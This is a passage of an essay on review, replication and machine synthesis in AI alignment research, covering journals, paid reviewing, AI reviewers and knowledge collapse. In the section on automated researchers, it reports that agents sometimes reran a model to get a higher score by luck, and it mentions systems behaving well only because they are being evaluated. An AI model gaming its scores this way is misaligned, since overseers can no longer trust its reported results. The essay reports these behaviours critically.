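Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations more strictly. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them, although they admit that they may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a program. They claim to understand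 only about half of the networks.

Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on inconsistent methods, but this seems doubtful, because Stander and colleagues deliberately used the same network and task. They also did much of what a cautious reviewer would ask for. When they removed all the neurons that didn't fit their account from 128 networks, 126 lost no accuracy. Several other alterations mostly produced the results they had predicted. However, Wu and colleagues later made the same alterations to a network that the coset account can't explain, and the results were qualitatively similar. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it only weakly.

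The first two papers lacked a test that could tell a complete explanation from a partial one. The case therefore supports stricter standards of evidence more than it supports another place to publish. It is also worrying, because settling even this much took 20 months for a network far simpler than any language model.

### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal is the most developed attempt to improve reviewing. Its managing editors are Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who co-compiled the 2020 bibliographic database. Eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy, make the scholarly decisions, and Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are among the advisers. Philanthropic funds are paying for its first year.

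The founders think every existing venue serves alignment badly in some way. They complain that journals are slow and often use reviewers who don't know the alignment literature, that scrutiny on forums is uneven, and that machine-learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in capability and rely on rushed reviewers.

They chose a journal over a conference partly because they want to publish all year and recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave similar reasons when it moved from a yearly deadline to rolling submissions in October 2026. When all the papers arrive at once, organisers end up assigning whichever reviewers are available, who may not know the subject.

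The Alignment Journal also lists papers under review on its website so that any researcher can volunteer to review one, though editors decide whether a volunteer is qualified. This could partly answer the charge of insularity, because an outsider who has spotted a flaw doesn't have to wait for an invitation.

The Alignment Journal has a narrow scope. Under its criteria, a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Editors also welcome experiments that test such a claim and rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. They reject most other empirical work without review, including benchmark papers and interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Of the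 three papers on permutations, the one by Wu and colleagues would probably fit best, because it contains proofs.

The editors want more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a reason the author can explain. Publishing these would give someone like Alice, in John Wentworth's story, a reason to record what she learned.

They also refuse surveys "without deep synthesis", but they accept synthesis that offers new insight, even if it has no new results. A careful paper on whether Christiano, Irving and Leike's proposals are equivalent would probably qualify, but an annotated reading list would not. That seems a sensible policy for a research journal, though newcomers will have to look elsewhere for basic overviews.

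This scope leaves out most of the literature, including much interpretability research, and a journal for the most theoretical work can't set standards of evidence for everyone else. The case for this scope is that theorists have fewer other places to publish, because the main conferences publish so little of their work. The organisers also point out that they can review a subject well only if they have a good editor for it.

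### Abstracts written by reviewers

Reviewers normally spend many hours on a paper, but readers learn only that it was accepted. The Alignment Journal will publish each accepted paper with a second abstract, now called a review summary, by one of its reviewers. The summary should help people decide whether to read the paper, so it covers weaknesses, earlier work and who is likely to benefit.

The organisers first tried this in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. One of the papers was Aryeh Brill's *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*. Brill's abstract reports that general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once a model reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, considers this the paper's most important observation but adds several caveats:

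- Nothing in Brill's mathematical model actually learns. It describes the best way to divide a fixed capacity between general and specialised circuits, and ignores training and the supply of data.
- The paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear suddenly above the threshold.
- It is unclear which parameter values are realistic, or what the practical implications are.

A newcomer who read only Brill's abstract could easily mistake the result for a prediction about how real models develop during training. Saurous's version makes that error much less likely. It probably helps that reviewers are instructed to describe specific faults and leave out any overall verdict.

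This arrangement has two gaps. Authors who can't accept a reviewer's wording may withdraw their paper, which gives editors a reason to soften criticism. Rejected papers also get no summary. Because the journal requires authors to post a preprint before they submit, a rejected paper stays online, and readers won't learn what was wrong with it unless a reviewer chooses to post their comments.

### Paying reviewers

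The Alignment Journal intends to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Its organisers gave this tentative schedule:

- a base payment of $100, plus $20 per page
- double the base payment for an excellent review
- $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

Suppose a reviewer writes an excellent review of a 20-page paper, finishes two weeks early and also writes the abstract. The payment is 2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500. An ordinary review of the same paper that arrives on the deadline earns $500.

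The organisers expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, and argue that this is reasonable when a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. But they warn that reviewers may argue with editors about quality bonuses or suspect that favourable reviews earn more, that editors may favour friends, and that other academics may suspect researchers of pocketing charitable money. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept payment, so the journal plans to let reviewers donate their payment to charity.

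ODYSSEY used a simpler scheme, which paid $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing cost about $850 per paper, including the abstract. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors afterwards. Authors and reviewers rarely clashed over the abstracts, though the organisers had worried that they would.

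The trial provides encouraging evidence about the abstracts but little about the effect of paying reviewers. The first reports may have been prompt because of the conference's deadlines, and the organisers had not sent the payments or surveyed the reviewers when they described the trial.

The journal began by inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open to everyone. The journal's website promised paid reviews and listed a paper under review on whether AI agents that may be misaligned can safely approve each other's actions. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission. The journal has been fully open for only six weeks, so it has had little time to build a record of published work.

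### Help from AI reviewers

The Alignment Journal will let authors and reviewers use language models freely. According to its plans for AI, the organisers see little point in duplicating what authors and reviewers can do with their own chatbots, so they are concentrating on tools for editors. Before a paper goes to reviewers, one such tool would flag mistakes that an editor can easily verify.

Another would suggest reviewers. Existing software relies largely on citations to identify related topics, so it may miss the connection between two groups that study the same thing in different words and never cite each other. A language model might find it. This would be particularly useful in a field as divided as alignment, although the evidence so far is a few favourable anecdotes.

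The organisers may also buy a specialised AI review of each paper, at roughly $30 to $50. Human reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it doesn't anchor them. People would still make the decisions, and AI would have a much smaller role than at Mirror, a journal in which language models do the research and write the papers.

The organisers consider a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 the strongest field evidence on machine reviewing. Each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria. The biggest lead, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2, was for finding technical errors. Respondents also rated the AI reviews as more prone to dwelling on minor issues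 (by 0.38 points) and to making technical errors (by 0.22).

The reviewers' own answers were more mixed. About 47% said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, and 49% said it had missed problems that people would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

These ratings probably overstate how good the AI reviews are. People chose whether to answer the survey, and authors were more favourable than reviewers, perhaps because a review without a score can't get their paper rejected. The organisers of the trial also inserted errors into copies of 120 accepted papers. Their multi-stage system's detection rate was 21 percentage points higher than a single prompt's. This test is more objective, but it compares two AI systems, so it can't show whether AI reviewers find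 more errors than people do.

An experiment at ICLR 2025 had a stronger design. A language model gave private feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, pointing out vague comments and objections that the paper had already answered. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. On this evidence, AI seems more useful for improving people's reviews than for replacing them. The Alignment Journal's organisers would like to try a similar system, with editors checking the feedback first.

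### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues want the field to keep reviewing papers after publication. Interpretability researchers already find many problems in published work, but they report them in chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers can't find them. Lan and colleagues propose collecting this material on one platform, including replications, failed attempts and small corrections that would never become papers.

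Researchers would also use the platform to debate guidelines. Each guideline would have its own page linking to the experiments for and against it, and anyone could propose a revision. Some of the example guidelines are simple, such as running a method on a randomly initialised network to check that it doesn't "find" the same structure there. Lan and colleagues cite reporting standards in biology and medicine as precedents.

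The most ambitious part is a record of which claims depend on which. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. AI agents would trace the dependencies, and people would check their work. The record would address the problem of wrong results more directly than anything the Alignment Journal plans, because a journal's review normally ends when the paper comes out. It is also the part furthest from existing practice, and it would work only if the agents correctly identified what each claim depends on.

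Some critics think it is too early to set standards, or fear that they would stifle new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that nobody should treat them as a checklist that proves a study right. The permutation papers suggest a harder problem, which is that such guidelines can stop people from repeating known mistakes but not from making new ones. One of the proposed guidelines is to test an explanation by intervening on the network, and Stander and colleagues did that. A more useful guideline would have said which interventions can distinguish a complete explanation from a partial one, but researchers could hardly have written it before Wu and colleagues did their work.

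The platform would also need people willing to contribute, and Lan and colleagues say they have no users yet. They accept that checking other people's work currently earns researchers little prestige. They propose a public profile that records each person's reviews, replications and corrections, which researchers could show to employers as programmers show their code. That might work if employers came to value it. But Rohin Shah and Larks were well known for their digests and still stopped, so recognition alone may not be enough.

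### A code of evidence

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety claims need stronger evidence than is standard in the rest of machine learning, and that the evidence should be stronger the worse the possible failure. Navaie reasons that a good benchmark score shows that a system can do something, whereas a safety claim means that some harmful behaviour will not occur, even under attack or in untested conditions. The system may also behave well in tests only because it is being evaluated.

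The resulting code has eight principles. Researchers should, for example, register their hypotheses in advance, publish null results, and keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they should commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. They may withhold dangerous or confidential material if they state what they are withholding and why. Reviewers or funders would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle.

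An audit of eight papers gave a kappa of 0.79, so scorers can apply the scale fairly consistently. This doesn't show that papers with high scores are right more often, which is what a funder would want to know.

To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie registered a study in which two coders assess at least 30 alignment papers. The results so far come from a pilot of ten papers: four on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness.

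| What the paper contains | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60–98% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Adequate disclosure of materials | 1 | 2–40% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |

Navaie considers the last row the strongest result and concludes that independent verification can't be common. But the interval is compatible with a true rate of more than one paper in four. If the full study also found none in 30 papers, the upper limit would fall to about 11%. The interval also accounts only for the small sample, not for coding mistakes, and the only coder was Navaie, whose proposed code the result supports.

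A more serious problem is that the test missed checks made after publication. A paper passed if it cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its own central claim, but other teams usually check a result after it comes out. *A Toy Model of Universality* would presumably have scored zero, even though two other teams later re-examined its claims. The pilot therefore shows that authors rarely obtain outside checks before they publish. To find out how often anyone checks a result at all, the study would have to track later citations of each paper.

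### Who does the checking

Some groups are trying to organise replication. According to Lan and colleagues, Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. This could help, because individual researchers have little to gain from repeating someone else's experiment. Anthropic has announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* an open-source replication of a model organism from one of its own earlier papers. Outsiders can now work with a version of the model, but a company that repeats its own work isn't providing an independent check.

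The Alignment Journal has no plans yet to publish replications of empirical work. Its organisers want to keep the initial scope narrow and theoretical. One of them thinks replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, though he sees a case for them and would leave the decision to the editorial board. A second team learns more by rebuilding an experiment from its description than by rerunning the released code, which is easier but reproduces any mistakes in the code.

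The policy could also distort the record. The journal welcomes refutations of published results, so it might publish a failed replication but would not publish a successful one. Readers would then be unable to tell a result that had passed several checks from one that nobody had tried to repeat.

Organisers of any of these schemes also have to find enough experts. The Alignment Journal's organisers acknowledge that it could become a bottleneck and lead researchers to chase status. Its rule against publishing the same work elsewhere makes submitting riskier for authors, who have to commit a paper to a journal with no reputation yet.

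At $3,000 a paper, reviewing all 744 safety papers that the three main conferences accepted in 2025 would cost about $2.2 million, which seems manageable. But at ODYSSEY's average of 2.5 reviews per paper, it would also take 1,860 careful reviews, mostly from people whom the conferences already ask to review. Some of them may spend more time reviewing if they are paid, and reviewers from neighbouring fields would help, but the time they all spend reviewing would come out of their own research.

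## The view that machines should read the literature

If expert readers are scarce, one option is to let language models do most of the reading. Rohin Shah's newsletter took him hundreds of hours in its first year, whereas an AI system at AAAI-26 reviewed all the submissions in less than a day.

Supporters of this view see advantages besides speed. A model can cover obscure papers as well as famous ones, and it can revise its account of a question whenever a new paper appears. It may also detect when two groups are studying the same problem under different names. The most ambitious hope is that models will connect results that no single person has read together.

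### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The classic example of such a connection comes from Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical background. In 1986 he suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Nobody had published the idea, but both halves of the argument were already in print. *EpiphaNet* describes how he put them together:

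- Papers on Raynaud's included a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells.
- Swanson searched the literature on such blood factors for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's. Some of these papers reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
- Taken together, the two groups of papers suggested that fish oil might relieve the disease.

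Swanson called this kind of finding "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that the knowledge goes unnoticed because researchers in the two fields are unaware of each other. Swanson later found a similar link between magnesium and migraine. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he worked on the Raynaud's link by hand, from titles. A machine that reads the full text of both literatures ought to find many more such links.

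The example is less conclusive than it sounds. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* reports that medical experiments verified the fish-oil hypothesis two years later. But the double-blind trial in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) had only 32 patients, divided between fish oil and olive oil. Its abstract also gives a different reason to expect a benefit, that fish oil helps blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so the doctors may have had the idea independently.

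*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a later attempt to automate the discovery. The program listed everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's and ranked the results. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared links and 1,512th by a more refined measure. Some of the candidates above it may also deserve a trial, so the low rank doesn't prove that the program failed, but finding connections was evidently much easier than choosing between them. A language model may choose better because it can evaluate the argument behind each link instead of counting links. Alignment researchers can also test many ideas with a few hours of computing, without the patients that a medical trial needs.

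### How an automated synthesis works

Suppose a researcher asks whether training a model to admit uncertainty also makes it less likely to deceive people. A typical system would answer in five steps, and different errors can enter at each:

1. It searches databases and the web, and perhaps follows citations from the papers it finds. It may miss papers that use other words, such as "calibration" or "honesty", and work that the databases don't cover, such as forum posts.
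2. It screens the results, usually by title and abstract. It may discard a paper that reports the relevant experiment only in an appendix, or keep one that mentions the subject in passing.
3. It extracts the claims and evidence from each remaining paper. It may misread a number, drop a condition such as "only in small models", or record the authors' speculation as a finding.
4. It drafts an answer with a citation for each claim. It may add something it remembers from training that none of the papers contain, attach a claim to the wrong paper, or state a conclusion more firmly than the evidence allows.
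5. It checks each citation against its source. It may approve a source that is about the right subject but doesn't support the claim. If the same model wrote the draft, it may also repeat its own misreading.

Strict instructions can prevent some of these errors. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested a prompt that required a source and page number for every claim and banned outside knowledge. Where the sources had no answer, the model had to say so in a fixed phrase. It also had to end with a ledger listing the supporting and contradicting sources for each theme, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty. A reader can check the ledger line by line, which is hard to do with a fluent essay.

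*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that a trustworthy synthesis should separate what researchers observed from how they interpreted it, and both from the system's own conclusions. It should also identify papers that analyse the same dataset, because they don't provide independent evidence.

The final check, whether a cited paper supports the claim, is less developed than the rest. The organisers of the Alignment Journal found many tools that confirm that a cited paper exists, but tools for this check were only just emerging, and one of them read only the cited paper's abstract.

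Even a perfect check of a system's citations would miss errors made in search and screening. Suppose 100 papers bear on a question. The search finds 90, screening wrongly discards nine of those, and the system misreports four of the remaining 81. Checking every citation would correct the four misreports but would not reveal the 19 missing papers, because the system never cites them. To find them, someone would have to repeat the search in another way or ask an expert what is missing.

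### What people have built for alignment

In their 2022 study, Kirchner and colleagues counted alignment articles and also assembled a machine-readable collection of texts. Besides Forum posts and arXiv papers, the collection included 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 23 books and 420 summaries from Shah's newsletter. They built prototypes that searched the collection, compared articles and summarised long ones. Jacques Thibodeau, one of the three lead authors, later wrote that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used the collection and that it supplied the text for Stampy.ai, a site that answers questions about AI safety.

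The collection, including its comparison material, contained about 54 million words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need 89 weeks to finish it. A model can process the text much faster, but not all at once. The collection comes to 89 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is 89 times what fits in a one-million-token context window. A system that "reads everything" therefore has to work from notes or retrieve a few documents at a time.

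In 2026, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built a database of such notes. Claude first found about 350 papers, partly from existing lists. The newcomer then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers, each with a summary and tags. The entries were meant to be short enough that a model working on a particular problem could look through all of them and choose which papers to read in full. The newcomer has found the database especially useful for locating datasets in little-known papers.

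This was a side project that took at most about a month, which is strong evidence that cataloguing now takes much less labour. However, the method has two weaknesses as a way of finding unnoticed connections. It can't include a group that never cites the starting papers, and such groups are where Swanson would have looked. The entries also have to be very short, because fitting 4,000 of them into a million tokens leaves each with at most 250 tokens, or about 150 words. The link between Raynaud's and fish oil could be found only if the summaries on both sides happened to mention blood viscosity.

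AI companies have started to build literature reviews into automated research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a system at Anthropic in which AI agents developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before these agents began, four "librarian" agents surveyed earlier work. Each covered a different area and wrote an entry for every method it found, giving the main idea, when the method would help and how to reproduce it. The librarians read the shared survey before adding to it, to avoid duplicates, and the research agents could add entries later.

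The survey seems to have helped. The researchers measured how much of the gap between an untrained model's score and a perfect score the agents closed. In the test on sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. When they couldn't read each other's results on a shared forum, the figure fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each score came from a single run, and the complete system scored 29.4% in one comparison and 23.3% in the other. That difference, which may be due to chance, is about as large as the effect of removing the forum.

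Reading the same survey may also have led the agents to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one earlier approach, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. The pattern resembles the crowding that Chu and Evans found among human readers, so machine reading won't necessarily draw attention to neglected work. On two other problems, though, the agents switched approaches when an alternative scored better. Across all ten problems, runs with more varied ideas did not do better.

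The best methods beat every idea submitted by 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic considers this an early sign that automating this kind of alignment training could soon be practical, and has released the system. Thibodeau writes in *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research* that Jan Leike of Anthropic sees automated alignment research as the best bet in the medium term, while the UK's AI Security Institute thinks it must first overcome a serious obstacle.

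Outside organisations may find it hard to keep up with the leading AI companies. Thibodeau co-founded Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to build a platform for automated safety research. The startup wound down in 2026, after he had left, and his former co-founder concluded that those companies build most such tools faster than an outside group can.

### The case for writing papers for machines

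If models are going to read most of the literature, researchers might do better to write for them. The automated journal Mirror goes further, as its interpretability papers are also intended for later models to learn from. The Living Library's *Mirror* reproduces the journal's argument. AI companies are rapidly automating research on making AI more capable, so interpretability research will fall behind unless it is automated too. Human scientists have time only for the most relevant, influential and surprising findings. Models can absorb far more, so they may benefit from incremental and confirmatory papers that people would skip. If those papers are on the open web, they will become training data for the systems that later do safety research.

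There is good evidence for one part of this argument, that ordinary papers leave out a lot that a machine could use. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 expert-written requirements for reproducing them, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4%. They also object that papers tell a tidy story and omit failed experiments, so other groups repeat them.

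Their alternative is a four-part package of files containing the claims and reasoning, the code with its settings, the raw results, and a tree of everything the researchers tried. A background program would compile most of this from the researchers' conversations with their coding agents, which might overcome people's usual reluctance to write up failures. Agents working from these packages instead of ordinary papers and code answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4%, and reproduced 64.4% of the results, up from 57.4%.

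The smaller gain in reproduction suggests that having the information often isn't enough. Records of failure sped up progress when agents tried to extend the research, but they could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside what earlier runs had explored. Nate Soares had the opposite worry about theorists, that newcomers would ignore earlier paths.

The experiment supports keeping fuller records of each study, not publishing many more studies. A human-written paper could come with such a record too. Under a proposal published in The Transmitter, a language model would draft a machine-readable summary to accompany every abstract, and the paper's authors would correct it. *Restructuring scientific papers for human and AI readers* would pair a short narrative for people with an appendix of code and structured data, and pass corrections and retractions on to every analysis that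 used the paper.

Such a system already exists on a very small scale. eLife's *Exploring AI’s potential for improving research engagement* describes a prototype that extracted 173 claims from ten neuroscience papers and recorded which claims depended on which, much as Lan and colleagues propose for interpretability. The prototype did 90% of the work automatically.

Jess Riedel of the Alignment Journal has described a possible future in which a researcher explains an idea to a model, the model writes it up, and readers learn about it from their own models. The written version could be very dense, skip the background and mark its uncertainty explicitly. That would save everyone time, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may be unable to follow records made mainly for machines, which would hinder oversight.

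### Whether models will weigh weak papers correctly

Mirror's argument depends most on later models giving each paper the right weight. Many small results can add up to strong evidence, but only if the reader judges their quality and independence well. In an invented example, a model starts 10% confident in a claim and then reads ten papers that support it.

| The ten papers | Correct confidence afterwards | Confidence of a model that misjudges them |
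|---|---|---|
| Independent results, each twice as likely if the claim is true | 99% | – |
| Ten reports of one such result | 18% | 99%, if it treats them as independent |
| Worthless papers | 10% | 87%, if it treats each as 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true |

The starting odds are 1 to 9. Ten independent results multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which gives about 114 to 1, or 99%. The last row shows the danger of reading many papers. Misjudging one worthless paper would raise the model's confidence only from 10% to 14%, but repeating that small mistake ten times would make it fairly confident in a claim for which it has no evidence.

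Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this kind of judgement in biology. They gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells, along with up to 16 results from related experiments. The models then estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the true one higher about three times in four.

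Their probabilities were much less useful. The test used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Half of the hypotheses were true, so a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that. On the whole, the models' probabilities were too low. Models also changed their estimates more than the evidence justified, and the order of the results affected their conclusions. A model that overreacts to each result seems poorly suited to reading a journal that intends to publish a very large number of them.

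Training helped considerably. A smaller open model that Igoe and colleagues trained on such questions scored 0.177. When they left one area of biology out of the training, the model's probabilities there were still sensible, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. A model trained on biology therefore probably couldn't judge interpretability papers well without further training. The biologists had 32,000 training questions with known answers in each area, and alignment has nothing comparable. Newer models may need less training, but researchers would still want questions with known answers to test them.

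Models also have trouble recognising retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. Without web access, the models classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. The models also couldn't make up for this by identifying bad work themselves. When Thelwall tested them on thousands of ordinary articles, they flagged "clear errors" in most of them, and in nearly all of them for some combinations of model and journal. A spot check found that some of the alleged errors were trivial or didn't exist.

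These were fairly small models, and any model that can search the web can look up a retraction. But Mirror is meant to reach later models through training, where a model may see a paper and its retraction separately and not reliably connect them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a small model confidently repeating a claim that scientists have since rejected. Looking papers up when a question arises seems safer but isn't a complete solution. *PseudoBench* (2026) warns that poor machine-written papers can turn up as search results or cited evidence in the next automated study.

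Weak papers could be less of a problem if a separate system graded them first. In *Kurate*, Vowels and Cummins (2026) used language models to score 4,347 papers on eight aspects of quality, including sample size, selective reporting and whether the researchers planned their analysis in advance. Grading at this scale is therefore feasible. However, 3,913 of the papers reported randomised trials, for which a grader can often compare the published result with a registration and protocol, and interpretability papers rarely have either.

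Automated researchers could keep such records more easily than people do. Each agent in Chen and colleagues' system had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and couldn't change the description afterwards. The precaution seems wise, because in 26 of the 1,601 attempts an agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. A journal that published only the lucky runs would appear to contain many independent confirmations, but if it published every attempt, a later model could at least count the failures.

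Complete records still wouldn't help if all the experiments missed the same thing. An automated journal could have repeated Stander and colleagues' tests of the permutation network hundreds of times and made their incomplete explanation look better supported each time.

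## The view that machine synthesis weakens understanding

Some critics would object to machine reading even if the summaries contained no mistakes. They worry about what happens to researchers and their field when fewer people read the original work. The best-known version of this argument is in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), by Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton.

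### Mistaking access for understanding

Messeri and Crockett start from the way scientists divide intellectual work. Nobody can know everything, so people rely on others they trust. This works well, but it makes it easy to mistake someone else's understanding for one's own. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well claimed, without any basis, to understand it better themselves. In other studies, people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, as did students after answering test questions with AI help.

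A researcher who reads a clear machine summary of the work on deceptive models may think she understands the subject better than she does, and realize this only when somebody asks her why two of the experiments disagree.

Messeri and Crockett call a tool that searches, evaluates and summarises the literature an "Oracle". They expect scientists to trust Oracles readily, because these tools seem more thorough and less biased than a human reader. They also cite evidence that people trust AI more when their workload is heavy or their task is difficult, and both are usually true for alignment researchers.

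The other half of the argument is about whole fields. If AI tools make some kinds of research easier, more people will do that research. Messeri and Crockett compare this to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. Researchers may then believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. In alignment, a tool that handles benchmark results better than conceptual arguments could make theoretical questions look less important than they are.

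They don't oppose all use of AI in science, and they think the risk may be low when researchers use it for tasks they could do themselves. But they doubt that better models would solve the problem, since people would trust better models more.

Messeri and Crockett's evidence for the illusion is suggestive, but it comes mostly from studies of the public and students, not of scientists using literature tools. It also doesn't show what researchers would read if they didn't have summaries. A researcher with one free day can read a summary of 100 papers or perhaps five of the papers in full. If she reads the five, she will probably understand them much better, but she may know less about what the other 95 contain. The argument is most convincing when a summary replaces papers she would otherwise have read.

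### Three separate harms

Critics of machine synthesis have at least three different harms in mind:

- **Readers lose skill.** Researchers learn to spot a weak experiment by reading many experiments closely. Someone who has only read summaries may not be able to tell when a summary is wrong.
- **Everyone reads the same summary.** Each reader may be well informed, but they all have the same blind spots.
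- **Cheap surveys bury good ones.** A newcomer who searches for an overview finds 20 and can't tell which one an expert wrote.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a lab could train its students to read closely and still have all of them start from the same summary.

A shared summary can hurt a field even when it helps every reader. Suppose ten researchers search the literature separately, and each has a 50% chance of missing an important paper. If their searches are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose they all read one machine summary that misses 10% of important papers. Each researcher is far less likely to miss the paper, but the chance that all ten miss it has risen about a hundredfold, to 10%.

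The danger is smaller than in the example, because real searches aren't independent. Researchers who share reading lists and supervisors tend to overlook the same papers, so a group that switches to one summary loses less diversity than calculated.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks whether people would correct this problem themselves. If everyone neglects unusual ideas, those ideas become more valuable, so someone should have a reason to look for them.

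Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose between learning from the whole curve, learning from an AI system that offers only the middle, and not learning at all. What they learn goes into a common pool, and the 100 most recent contributions determine public knowledge. People earn more if they bring public knowledge closer to the true curve, but they have to estimate each option's value from earlier rounds.

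Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

| Price of learning from AI | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as learning from the whole curve | 0.09 |
| 20% lower | 0.22 |
| 50% lower | 0.40 |

Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth than the first, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09. Either way, the rewards for finding neglected ideas didn't prevent the collapse. The damage was smaller when people learned faster which source was worth more.

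The result depends on what each new generation takes as its starting point. Suppose a field has 100 ideas, and a summary covers the best-known 60% of whatever it draws on:

| Generation | Ideas known if every summary draws on the originals | Ideas known if it draws on what the last generation knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | 22 |
| 5 | 60 | 8 |

Peterson assumes something like the right-hand column, in which each generation takes what the last one knew to be the whole field. When Peterson removed this assumption, the public still lost the tails, but the loss didn't get worse over time. Readers who go back to the sources can also stop the decline. If each generation in the example recovered a tenth of the missing ideas from the originals, the number of known ideas would level off at about 22 instead of falling towards zero.

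Peterson's AI is also very narrow, leaving out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the curve. Peterson found little effect with a cut-off of two standard deviations, which leaves out only about 5%.

The "generations" can be groups of people or steps in a chain of machines, as when a model summarises a paper that another model wrote from machine-edited sources. Alignment is partly protected because most of the originals are online and a good tool can retrieve them. But the field is growing so quickly that many authors must be fairly new to it. If they learn the field from summaries and then write the papers that the next summaries draw on, alignment could end up closer to the right-hand column.

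In other models, too, the outcome seems to depend on whether people keep checking. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI system that tracks the population's average. They found a version of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because copiers depend on others to do the learning. The paradox disappeared when people learned for themselves after a copied answer failed. In alignment, a researcher may not find out for years that a copied claim has failed.

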